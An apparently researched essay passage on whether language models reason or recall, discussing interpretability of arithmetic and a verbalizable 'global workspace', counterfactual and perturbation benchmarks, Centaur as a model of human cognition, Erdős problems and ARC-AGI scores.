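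Several weak rules can together pick out a single answer. The range from 150 to 180 contains 31 whole numbers. Suppose, again with invented rules, that a second neuron favours even answers, which leaves 16, and a third favours answers ending in 8, which leaves 158, 168 and 178. A fourth that favours answers between 140 and 165 then leaves only 158. In the network, the rules add to answers' scores instead of ruling answers out, but the correct answer still scores highest if enough rules favour it.

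The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to a recognisable type of rule, then switched off the neurons for one type of rule at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95% on problems that fitted the rule, and by less on other problems. It didn't fall to zero, partly because several rules supported each answer. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models used a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorised sums.

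There are about 500,000 ways to add two whole numbers with a total of 1,000 or less, but only 3,200 neurons in Llama3-8B are important for addition, which suggests that the model hasn't memorised each sum. The models also differ from a general algorithm such as column addition, which works for numbers of any length and always gives the right answer if each step is right. They sometimes failed even on small numbers, because the relevant rules, though plentiful, gave the right answer too little support.

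The result may depend on how the models tokenize numbers. Llama 3's tokenizer turns each whole number up to about 1,000 into a single token, but column addition needs separate digits. Nikankin and colleagues say that models that process one digit at a time might add differently.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's two pathways also consist of rough ranges and memorised endings, so the two studies differ more about what to call the mechanism than about how it works. A model can use such lookups and still reason in steps. When Claude 3.5 Haiku calculated (4 + 5) × 3, it found each result by lookup and combined the results in sequence, with the features for 4 + 5 supplying 9 to the multiplication instead of making the model output 9.

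### A global workspace

For one step to use the result of another, the network needs a way to make results available. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s that the brain does this through a global workspace. In his theory, many specialised processes run in parallel, mostly without access to one another's results. A few results at a time enter a shared workspace, which broadcasts them to the other processes. People can put these results into words, hold them in mind and reason with them, while everything else happens automatically. Working memory plays a similar role in the Common Model of Cognition, where the other parts communicate through it. Baars's theory is mainly about consciousness, but a workspace would also be useful for intelligence because it would let a system apply any operation to any intermediate result.

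Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, argue that Claude models have developed something similar. They looked for internal activity that a model could put into words, using a technique they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, they calculated:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Here h(ℓ, t) is the vector at layer ℓ and position t, and h(final, t′) is the final-layer vector at the same or a later position, from which the model predicts a token. The derivative measures how a small change in the first vector affects the second. Averaging it over a thousand texts gives each token in the vocabulary a direction in the network's internal space. Activity in that direction makes the model more likely to produce the token at some point. The "J-space" is the part of the activity that a small number of these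 directions, usually no more than 25, can account for.

The technique finds activity related to possible output, so an effect of that activity on what the model said would be unsurprising. The researchers therefore tested for five properties of a workspace, mostly in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Property | Example of a test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal report | The model silently chooses a sport, and the researchers replace "soccer" with "rugby" internally | It names rugby; across many categories, 88% of such swaps put the new item among its five likeliest answers |
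| Control | The model copies a sentence while it thinks about citrus fruits | "Orange" appears in the J-space but not in the text |
| Internal reasoning | The model gives the number of legs on "the animal that spins webs", with "spider" replaced by "ant" | The answer changes from 8 to 6; swaps like this worked for 70% of two-step questions |
| Flexible use | The same swap of France for China, in questions about capital, language and continent | Each answer becomes the right one for China; in wider tests, 76 of 192 swaps worked, or 101 at double strength |
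| Selectivity | "Spanish" replaced by "French" while the model reads a Spanish passage | Asked for a famous author in that language, it names Victor Hugo; asked to continue the passage, it still writes Spanish |

The spider test is a more systematic form of the Dallas experiment. To check whether the direction for "spider" already contained the answer 8, in which case the swap would only have exchanged one answer for another, the researchers compared it with swapping the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network, as expected if the model found the animal first and the number of legs afterwards. In a longer example, Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and the values 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the J-space in that order in successive layers.

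They also identified the intermediate concepts without using the lens, then split each representation into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The part inside accounted for roughly 10% to 15% of the variation. Swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials, while swapping the much larger remainder did so in only 28%. This is their best evidence against the concern that the technique simply finds what it was built to find.

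When researchers suppressed the ten strongest J-space directions at each position, Sonnet 4.5 could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions almost as well as before. With the heaviest suppression, its accuracy on two-step questions fell nearly to zero, and it did worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 at translation, analogies and decoding ciphers. The suppressed model did much better on mathematics problems when it could write out its working, because it could then keep intermediate results in the text. Anthropic's summary for general readers says that without the J-space Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions", which goes beyond these results.

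The researchers also tested three structural signatures of a workspace:

- **Location.** Meaningful content appeared about a third of the way through the layers and gave way to the next token just before the end.
- **Limited capacity.** The J-space accounted for at most a tenth of the variation in activity. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time.
- **Broadcast.** In the middle layers, the feed-forward parts amplified J-space directions about ten times as much as random ones. A small set of attention heads also specialised in carrying J-space content between positions.

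### How close is the match?

Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that Claude reproduces the brain's workspace. In the brain, signals loop back and can sustain a thought for as long as needed, but a transformer has no such loops while it computes a token. The researchers argue that its stack of layers can replace a loop for as many steps as there are layers. Beyond that, the model has to write tokens and read them back, and tokens carry much less information than its internal vectors. They also found no clearly separate specialised processes like those the theory describes.

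In the neuronal version of the theory, information enters the workspace through "ignition", a sudden commitment to one interpretation. The researchers tested this by giving the model blends of two country names in the same sentence. In early layers, the model's activity varied smoothly with the blend, but from the first workspace layers onward, it switched sharply from one country to the other. They say it is still unclear whether this is the same kind of competition as in the brain.

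The lens only produces a list of words, which is a more serious limitation for Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. If the list contains "John", "Mary" and "loves", it doesn't show who loves whom. The researchers acknowledge that the model may connect concepts in ways the lens can't detect. The work on Llama 3 suggests how a network could keep track of roles, but nobody has shown that Claude's workspace does this for complex thoughts.

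Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* contains invited responses from outside experts, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who developed the neuronal version of global workspace theory with Jean-Pierre Changeux. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say their comments grew out of exchanges with Jack Lindsey, one of the researchers, in May and June 2026. Anthropic's paper was still changing then, partly in response to their questions. Their involvement probably improved the tests, but it doesn't replace an independent replication. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the findings don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences, which is a separate question from whether the workspace helps the model reason.

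### An architecture that nobody designed

Engineers design a transformer's layers and attention heads, but they did not program Llama 3's three groups of heads or Claude's workspace. Gurnee and colleagues found the workspace in a base model, before any post-training, and concluded that next-token prediction is enough to produce one.

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) examined how such mechanisms develop by training networks from scratch on a task like the one with repeated words. Networks trained on few words and few rules relied on simple statistics at first and developed symbolic mechanisms only after much more training, so a network that depends on shortcuts may later stop doing so. The development of symbolic mechanisms depended on variety in the data, but not on biases built into the network's design. Yang and colleagues had wondered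 whether transformers have a head start in developing them, because attention already compares items and separates the search for information from the information it retrieves.

In Rosenbloom's terms, these learned mechanisms are content, because they consist of parameter values. But after training they stay the same from task to task, like the fixed parts of a cognitive architecture. A model could therefore have a workspace or variables even if no engineer put them there. Still, finding some parts of a mind doesn't show that the rest are present. For example, a workspace inside a network with fixed parameters doesn't let the network learn permanently from what it does.

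### Do heuristics count as reasoning?

People use shortcuts too, and they would rarely count as reasoning if reasoning required a perfectly general procedure at every step. Most adults remember that 6 + 9 is 15 and don't work it out. Peter Wason's experiments in the 1960s showed that people are poor at applying abstract logical rules, and later work showed that they often do much better when the same rule concerns something familiar, such as a legal drinking age.

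A language model can use heuristics and still represent a situation internally. Nikankin and colleagues cite work suggesting that even Othello-GPT, which represents the board and uses that representation to choose moves, relies on many narrow rules.

The more important questions are how the heuristics combine and what happens when none of them applies. A representation of Texas that any later step can use helps to answer many more questions than a fixed link from Dallas to Austin, even if the model finds the capital by simple recall. By this standard, the experiments with swapped concepts are evidence of a limited kind of reasoning, since the swaps often failed and most of the problems had only two or three steps.

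People can also fall back on a general method. Someone who can't add two 30-digit numbers mentally can do it on paper, one column at a time. A language model can use its chain of thought in the same way, to follow a procedure that wouldn't fit into a single pass through its layers. Nikankin and colleagues took the answer from the token immediately after the equals sign, so their experiment couldn't show whether the models could use such a method.

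## Which behavioural tests separate reasoning from recall?

Researchers have traced how language models work internally on only a few kinds of task, so for the rest they rely on behaviour. Because a general method and a memorised pattern can give the same answer to a familiar question, researchers usually change the question so that memorised patterns fail but the reasoning required stays the same. A model with a general method should then do about as well as before, while one that relied on patterns should do worse. But any solver should do worse if the change has made the question harder, so researchers also need to give both versions to people and compare how much accuracy people and models lose.

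### Why scores can mislead

In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell reports that GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems that appeared before its training data ended in 2021, and much worse on later ones. The earlier problems, or close variants of them, were probably in its training data, which is called contamination. New questions prevent a model from recalling exact answers, but it may still solve them with a routine that only works for the familiar form of the problem. Mitchell also describes a network that classified photographs of skin lesions very accurately, but was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. Rulers often appeared in its training pictures of malignant lesions and rarely in the others.

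A low score can also mislead. Linguists distinguish competence, what someone knows or can do, from performance, what they do on a given occasion. A fluent speaker who gets lost in a very long sentence still knows the grammar. Firestone's *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) applies the distinction to machines and discusses how to tell whether a strange failure reflects a deep or a superficial difference from people. For example, image classifiers, which have to pick a label from a list, sometimes label a meaningless pattern as a familiar object. People would not do this spontaneously, but when Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone gave people the same patterns and a choice of labels, they picked the machine's label more often than chance. Part of the apparent difference came from giving people and machines different tasks.

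Critics also tend to compare machines with an idealised person, a bias that *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation". Peter Wason's selection task shows how far real people can fall short of that ideal. In a standard version, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The solver must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule. The answer is A and 7, since a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but many people choose A and 4.

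*Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* reports results for a modified version in three languages. In English, 19% of the human participants answered correctly, compared with 85% for ChatGPT, 98% for Claude and 100% for Gemini. The low human score doesn't mean that four out of five people can't reason. ChatGPT scored 88% in Hebrew but 45% in Russian, although the logic is the same in every language. Memorised patterns would produce that kind of unevenness, but the human scores also varied, from 19% in English to 49% in Russian, so the versions or the groups of participants may have differed in other ways.

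### Addition in base nine

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the questions in 11 kinds of task. They called the changed versions counterfactual because each one alters a condition that people normally take for granted, such as the number base in arithmetic.

Base nine has only the digits 0 to 8, and "10" means nine. To add 27 and 62 in base nine:

1. Add the right-hand digits. 7 + 2 is nine, which is 10 in this notation, so write 0 and carry 1.
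2. Add the left-hand digits and the carried 1. 2 + 6 + 1 is nine again, so write 0 and carry 1.
3. Write the carried 1 in front. The answer is 100.

In ordinary notation, this is 25 + 56 = 81. The procedure is the column addition that children learn at school, except that the solver carries at nine instead of ten. A solver that recalls ordinary sums will answer 89, which isn't a valid number in base nine.

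Wu and colleagues added easy comprehension checks to make sure that a model had understood the new condition. In arithmetic, they asked for the number after a given one (in base nine, 20 comes after 18). The table gives GPT-4's accuracy when they told it to think step by step.

| Task | Change | Standard version | Changed version | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base nine instead of ten | 98% | 39% | 90% |
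| Working out what a program returns | Positions in a list start at 1 instead of 0 | 74% | 25% | 91% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap starting squares | 88% | 54% | 100% |
| Completing a set of cards in the game SET | The rule for one attribute is reversed | 100% | 61% | 96% |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 99% | 83% | 97% |

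Guessing would have given 50% on the chess task, so GPT-4 could barely judge the altered openings. It kept most of its accuracy on the logic task.

The results for other bases help to distinguish unfamiliarity from difficulty. GPT-4 scored 60% in base eight and 74% in base 16, which programmers often use, but 57% in base 11. Base 16 needs six extra digits and is further from ordinary arithmetic than base nine or 11, so if only difficulty mattered, GPT-4 should have scored lower in base 16 than in base 11. These results suggest that its skill was partly tied to the versions of a task that people write about, as does its ability to decode shift ciphers only with common shifts.

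However, GPT-4's accuracy in base nine rose from 39% to 88% when the prompt included 16 worked examples, and in base eight it rose to almost 100%. Wu and colleagues emphasise the gap that remained, but the improvement is just as informative. The model's parameters hadn't changed, and 16 examples can't cover the thousands of possible two-digit sums. Either the examples brought out a procedure the model already had, or it could learn one from a short demonstration. Both explanations imply that the model was more capable than its first score suggested.

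Wu and colleagues reject a strict choice between reasoning and reciting. GPT-4 scored above chance on most changed tasks, and models that did better on a standard task usually did better on its changed version too. They didn't test people, but they suggest that people might also do worse under unfamiliar conditions when short of time, and could generalise given time to reason and revise. This is plausible for base-nine arithmetic, which anyone who understands carrying can work through slowly on paper. It is less certain for other tasks, such as finding a note of a tune in a different key. Musicians often recall the note in the usual key first and then convert it, which adds a step.

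### Word problems with a useless detail

A second way to change a problem is to alter only its numbers or add something irrelevant. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular collection of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren, into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. They also made versions with extra conditions, such as a discount on large bills, and versions with a detail that didn't affect the answer.

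In one of these questions, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Useless detail |
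|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (a small Microsoft model) | 85% | 81% | 38% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 95% | 88% | 63% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 93% | 94% | 77% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that current models couldn't reason logically and instead tried to copy reasoning steps from their training data. Their three changes support this claim to different degrees.

The drop with new names and numbers is weak evidence. A score on 100 questions is uncertain, and the standard error of a score p on n questions is:

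standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For o1-preview's 96%, this is about two percentage points, so a drop of just over three points could easily be chance. Desi Ivanova and colleagues made a similar criticism, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results aren't statistically significant under the test Ivanova prefers. Mirzadeh and colleagues could reply that 21 of the 25 models scored higher on the original questions than the centre of their range on the new versions. But all the models answered the same 100 originals, which may have been slightly easier than the new versions.

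Adding conditions to a problem makes it longer, so a drop in accuracy is hard to interpret. The small model's accuracy fell by more than half, but o1-preview's hardly changed. Since o1-preview is a stronger model of the same general kind, the small model's drop can't reflect a limit of language models in general.

The useless details reduced every strong model's accuracy, and adding eight solved versions of the same question to the prompt helped only some models. The study didn't test people, but teachers know this mistake well. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble told young schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Of 97 children, 76 calculated an age from the two numbers. They had learned to use every number in a school problem, and a model trained on school problems could pick up the same habit.

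Most adults would ignore the small kiwis, though, and o1-preview made mistakes that are harder to excuse. One question gave the prices Liam must pay now and mentioned that prices were 10% lower last year. The model used last year's prices and answered $261.90 instead of $291. It could do every calculation but misjudged which ones the question required. This is a failure of reasoning, but it doesn't show that the model never reasons, since o1-preview still correctly answered 77% of the questions with useless details.

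### Letter strings in a scrambled alphabet

Unlike these two studies, the disputed research on letter-string analogies compares models with people. If "abcd" changes to "abce", what should "ijkl" change to? Most people say "ijkm", replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023) that GPT-3 matched or outperformed college students on most of the analogies they tried. Their tests included grids of digits modelled on a well-known intelligence test, with up to three rules at once. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* notes that GPT-3 largely surpassed people on these grids.

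Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell replied in 2024 with tests that used scrambled alphabets. Suppose the prompt says that the alphabet begins f, q, a, t, m, r. If "fqat" changes to "fqam", then "qatm" should change to "qatr", because r follows m. The rule is the same as before, but remembered sequences such as "ijkm" no longer help. People did almost as well with scrambled alphabets as with the normal one, while GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did clearly worse. Lewis and Mitchell also checked that the models could name the next letter in a scrambled alphabet. Since people lost little accuracy, scrambling the alphabet hadn't made the problems much harder for a solver with a general method. The models' drop in accuracy is therefore better evidence that they relied on familiar sequences than the loss in base nine.

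Webb and his colleagues replied that scrambled alphabets also test how well a system tracks positions in a list, which language models do poorly for reasons unrelated to analogy. When they let a version of GPT-4 write and run code, it solved the scrambled problems about as well as people did. The code could look up a letter's position, but GPT-4 still had to work out which rule connected the first pair of strings. This suggests that GPT-4 could find the analogy but often failed to apply it without code. Lewis and Mitchell had still found a real difference between GPT-4 and people, who can do both without a computer. Whether that difference matters depends on whether the system being judged includes its tools.

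### Harder changes for newer models

The models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores don't tell us how well current systems perform. Even within that period, the gaps narrowed on some tests, as in o1-preview's results with extra conditions. More recent studies change the tests in ways that require additional inference.

*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) tests whether models can work out what a program would have returned if its input had been different. In a simple invented example, a program doubles its input and adds a hidden number, and an input of 3 gives 11. To find what an input of 5 would have given, the solver must first infer that the hidden number is 5, then rerun the program mentally with the new input, which gives 15. If the question states the hidden number, the solver can skip the first step. OpenAI's o4-mini and the open model QwQ-32B were nearly perfect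 on questions without that step, but got fewer than half right when they had to infer the hidden part. Models without a chain of thought could score over 70% on the easier questions, but mostly scored below 10% on the harder ones when the program contained a certain kind of loop.

This is a real weakness, but we can't attribute it to recall as confidently as we can a failure with a scrambled alphabet, because the harder questions also change the reasoning required. They add a step, and working backwards through a loop may be much more difficult than running it forwards.

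*The Illusion of What If* (August 2026) tested six recent models on open-ended questions about how the consequences of a changed premise would spread. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best, but all six were far from perfect. The models did better on scientific and technical scenarios, where stable mechanisms often determine what follows. Open-ended questions like these are closer to planning and policy than base-nine addition is, but they are harder to score because well-informed people may disagree about the consequences. Part of the shortfall may therefore come from uncertainty about the right answer.

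### The Illusion of Thinking

Another approach is to keep a puzzle's rules fixed and make it larger. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the solver moves the n − 1 smaller ones to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the smaller ones on top of it. The number of moves is therefore:

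M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1

which gives M(n) = 2^n − 1. Three disks take seven moves and ten disks take 1,023. Larger versions need more patience but no new idea.

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple used this puzzle and three others to compare models that write a long chain of thought with similar models that don't. The reasoning models had no advantage on the smallest puzzles and a clear one on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain size, both kinds failed. On ten disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost never produced a complete solution. As the puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed, these models wrote shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their length limit. Giving them the solution procedure made little difference.

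Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which he later said had begun as a joke and contained mistakes. Two of its criticisms were still serious. The first was that models had to write out every move, and sometimes cut the list short, writing that it would be too long. When Lawsen asked for a program to print the moves instead, models produced a correct one for 15 disks.

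The second criticism concerned a river-crossing puzzle, in which pairs of people must cross in a small boat and nobody may be with another person's partner unless their own partner is also present. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle can't be solved for six or more pairs. The Apple researchers included such cases and counted every answer as a failure, so a model that correctly called the puzzle impossible would have scored zero.

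These criticisms account for only some of the failures. If each move takes about ten tokens, 15 disks require more than 300,000 tokens, far above the Apple study's limit of 64,000. Ten disks require only about 10,000, so the limit can't explain the failures there, although a model's tendency to avoid writing long lists might. Models also failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 crossings, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves. The Apple researchers suggested that river puzzles of this size might be rare online, but that is doubtful because the version with three couples is a centuries-old classic.

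The study still shows that these models followed long procedures unreliably, even when given the procedure. Compounding errors could cause much of this, since one wrong move in 1,023 makes the answer wrong, and the study didn't test how many people could avoid such a mistake. The shorter chains of thought are harder to explain this way, because a struggling solver would do better to work longer.

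The study is weaker evidence on whether models reason or recall. Many programming textbooks include the recursive solution to the Tower of Hanoi, so a model that writes a correct program for 15 disks may be recalling it. Writing out the moves takes accuracy but little insight once the procedure is known, and a person who needed the full list for 15 disks would also be wise to write a program.

### Does Centaur think like a person?

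A model that made the same choices as people across many tasks, including the same mistakes, might seem to think as they do. In Nature in 2025, Marcel Binz, Elif Akata and colleagues presented Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. They started with Llama 3.1 and trained a small set of additional parameters on written records, each describing one participant's whole session. The training also made the model's internal activity match people's brain activity more closely.

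In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), Wei Liu and Nai Ding tested Centaur with misleading instructions, which often left its predictions unchanged. In one version, they replaced the instructions with an order to give a particular answer every time.

The result is weaker evidence than it seems about what Centaur can understand. Centaur is meant to predict a participant's behaviour, and if a record shows that someone has ignored an instruction 50 times, even a careful reader would expect them to ignore it again. A cleaner test would change the instructions in a way that changes what real participants do, then check whether Centaur's predictions change to match.

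Researchers who study cognitive architectures object to inferring from a model's human-like choices that it uses human-like processes. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "ascription fallacy". Centaur's training rewards agreement with people, so we would expect it to agree with them whatever process it uses. The paper compares Centaur to an aeroplane, which flies like a bird in one sense but doesn't explain how birds fly.

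They also tried to get the same results without Centaur's training, using the two-step task, which psychologists designed to distinguish two ways of learning. In a common version, the player chooses between two spaceships. Each ship usually flies to its own planet but sometimes goes to the other, and the chance of a reward on each planet changes gradually. Suppose a ship makes a rare trip to the other planet and the player gets a reward. A player who just repeats successful choices will take the same ship again, while one who uses a model of the task will switch, because the other ship usually goes to the planet where the reward was. People's choices show a mixture of both.

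Da Pelo and colleagues gave other language models a description of the task's structure but no training on it. Some of these models fitted human choices about as well as Centaur, and the differences weren't always statistically significant. Models without Centaur's training could also match brain activity closely. So a good fit isn't evidence of anything specific to Centaur's training. But the comparison models were also language models that had learned from a vast amount of human writing. If they and Centaur share a partly human-like process, they would all fit well. To show that a good fit can come from a process unlike a human's, researchers would need a system known to use such a process.

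*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects more fundamentally that Centaur proposes no mechanisms of cognition. The same method could model any behavioural data, including data that didn't come from people, so it leads at best to a unified model of behaviour. ACT-R traces a slow response to a particular mechanism, which a psychologist can test, whereas Centaur predicts the response without explaining it, unless researchers can find an explanation inside the network.

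None of this limits how capable Centaur or its base model could be, because a system can be intelligent without working as people do. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 language models with people on 258 experiments about everyday reasoning, such as judging who is to blame for an accident. On experiments in text, the squared correlation between a model's average answers and people's was 0.59 for the best model, while the reliability of the human answers was 0.93. Newer and larger models matched people more closely, but this match improved much more slowly than their scores in mathematics, science and programming. Many of the questions have no objectively right answer, so a model that disagrees with people about blame hasn't necessarily reasoned badly.

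### Problems that nobody has solved

A mathematical problem that really is open is the most demanding form of the uncontaminated test, because there is no published solution to recall or imitate. The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom lists on a website. In October 2025, the OpenAI executive Kevin Weil claimed that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom explained that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found existing papers that solved the problems, which was still useful to mathematicians.

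In January 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao reported an early case that held up better. AI systems had solved Erdős problem 728, a question about when certain products of factorials divide others, more or less autonomously, after feedback on a first attempt. They also wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Nobody had found the result in earlier work, although a search turned up similar results with similar methods. In September 2026, the research institute Epoch AI announced FrontierMath Erdős, a test based on problems of this kind.

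If a model solves an open problem and the solution has been checked, the model cannot have recalled that solution. It also cannot be anything like Block's look-up table, since no programmer could have stored an answer that nobody knew. A correct new proof is strong evidence of competence, because a system with no relevant ability is very unlikely to produce one. Failure is weaker evidence of incompetence, since a capable solver can fail for many reasons.

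The system may still have combined known methods in a new way. That alone doesn't disqualify its work from counting as reasoning, because much published mathematics does the same. The answer depends on how large a step the system had to take, which mathematicians have to judge case by case. For problem 728, the similar earlier results suggest that the step was modest.

A single success doesn't show how reliable a system is. Because a computer can check formal proofs, a system can make many attempts and keep only the one that works. With thousands of attempts, even a system that nearly always fails is likely to succeed at least once. Such a system would be almost useless on a task where nobody could check its answers. Readers therefore need to know how many problems a system tried, how many attempts it made and what help it had from people, as well as which problems it solved.

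People who can do research mathematics can usually handle easier reasoning too. Mitchell argues in The Yale Review that it isn't safe to assume the same of current AI, which can do very well on one problem and fail on another that people find similar. A new proof is strong evidence that a system can reason about mathematics, but weaker evidence that it will notice when a detail in an everyday question is irrelevant.

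## What do the ARC-AGI scores show about learning new tasks?

A system that solves an open mathematical problem may have practised the skills it needs on thousands of similar problems. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued that skill at a task isn't intelligence. He designed a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to measure how well a system learns skills it hasn't practised.

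### Skill and what it costs to acquire

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. He states this formally using algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Without the weights for how much each task matters, his formula comes to roughly this:

intelligence ≈ average over tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

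Priors are what the system knows about the task before it starts learning, and experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the system has to work out because its training doesn't determine it. This share is zero if training covers every situation that will come up.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two programs reach a skill of 1 at a new board game and that the generalisation difficulty is 0.5 for both. The first used 10 units of priors and experience, so it scores 0.05. The second used 1,000 units, so it scores 0.0005. A developer with unlimited data can train a program to any level of skill, but the extra data lowers the program's score, because it increases the denominator and reduces the generalisation difficulty by covering more situations. Block's look-up table would score zero, because its programmers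 anticipated every conversation and so its generalisation difficulty would be zero.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of it. In practice, nobody can calculate the formula for a language model, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program and nobody knows how much of a model's training text is relevant to a given puzzle. ARC is designed to get around this with puzzles that need very little prior knowledge and come with only a few examples.

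### From grids to games

Each puzzle in the first version, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. Willison (2024) describes a puzzle with rectangles and some single blue squares. A solver could proceed as follows:

1. Compare the two grids in the first example. In the second grid, blue lines join the single blue squares, and some of the rectangles have turned blue.
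2. Look for what the changed rectangles have in common. A line passes through each of them.
3. Check this rule against the other examples.
4. Draw the lines on the new grid, turn the rectangles they cross blue, and leave the rest alone.

The rule applies only to this puzzle, so a solver can't look it up. People take about 30 seconds on average for a puzzle of this kind, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Chollet and Mike Knoop set up the foundation, which is usually called ARC Prize and now runs the tests.

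ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, uses the same format but harder rules. A solver may have to apply several rules in order, or work out from the examples what a shape stands for. People take about five minutes on each puzzle.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal, so the player has to experiment to learn how the game works, guess the goal, and plan. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also had a program play at random for a million steps to make sure that random play couldn't win any level after the first.

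The score depends on how many moves the system makes. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the rule for each level:

level score = (human moves / AI moves)², up to a maximum of 1

A system that takes 100 moves where the human baseline is 10 scores 1%. Later levels carry more weight. Only moves that affect the game are counted, so the time a system spends thinking between moves doesn't affect its score.

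### The human baselines

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games. This means that some people solved each game, not that every person solved all of them. The human scores for ARC-AGI-1 are also easy to misread, because they come from different groups and puzzle sets. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, but H-ARC, a study of about 1,700 people, found an average of about 64% on the public evaluation puzzles.

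OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI benefits from a low human figure, but this one is plausible because the scoring rule gives only 51% to someone who finishes every level with 1.4 times the baseline number of moves.

The baseline also seems to have changed. At launch it was the number of moves taken by the second-best of ten first-time players, but ARC Prize's September report describes it as the median among players who completed the level. If the second-best player took 40 moves and the median player took 60, a system that took 60 would score 44% against the first baseline and 100% against the second. Scores from March and September may therefore not be strictly comparable, although a system that completes hardly any levels would score near zero against either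 baseline.

### The course of the scores

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 0% | – | – |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 5% | – | – |
| o3 preview (December 2024) | 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times the computing | – | – |
| Winner of the 2025 ARC Prize competition | – | 24% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (March 2026) | – | – | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (mid-2026) | over 90% | over 90% | 7.8% |
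| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | – | – | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| GPT-6.2 (November 2026) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Making models larger hardly improved ARC scores for the first five years. The Decoder reported in 2025 that GPT-4.5, a much larger model than its predecessors, reached only about 10%. Scores rose once systems began to adapt while working on a puzzle. One method in the 2024 competition briefly retrained a network on each puzzle's examples and reached 53.5%. o3 adapted by writing a long chain of thought. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper says that base models without such adaptation still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. This supports the sceptics' claim that pretraining alone produces little ability to handle new tasks, but it doesn't support extending that claim to the reasoning models built on top of pretraining.

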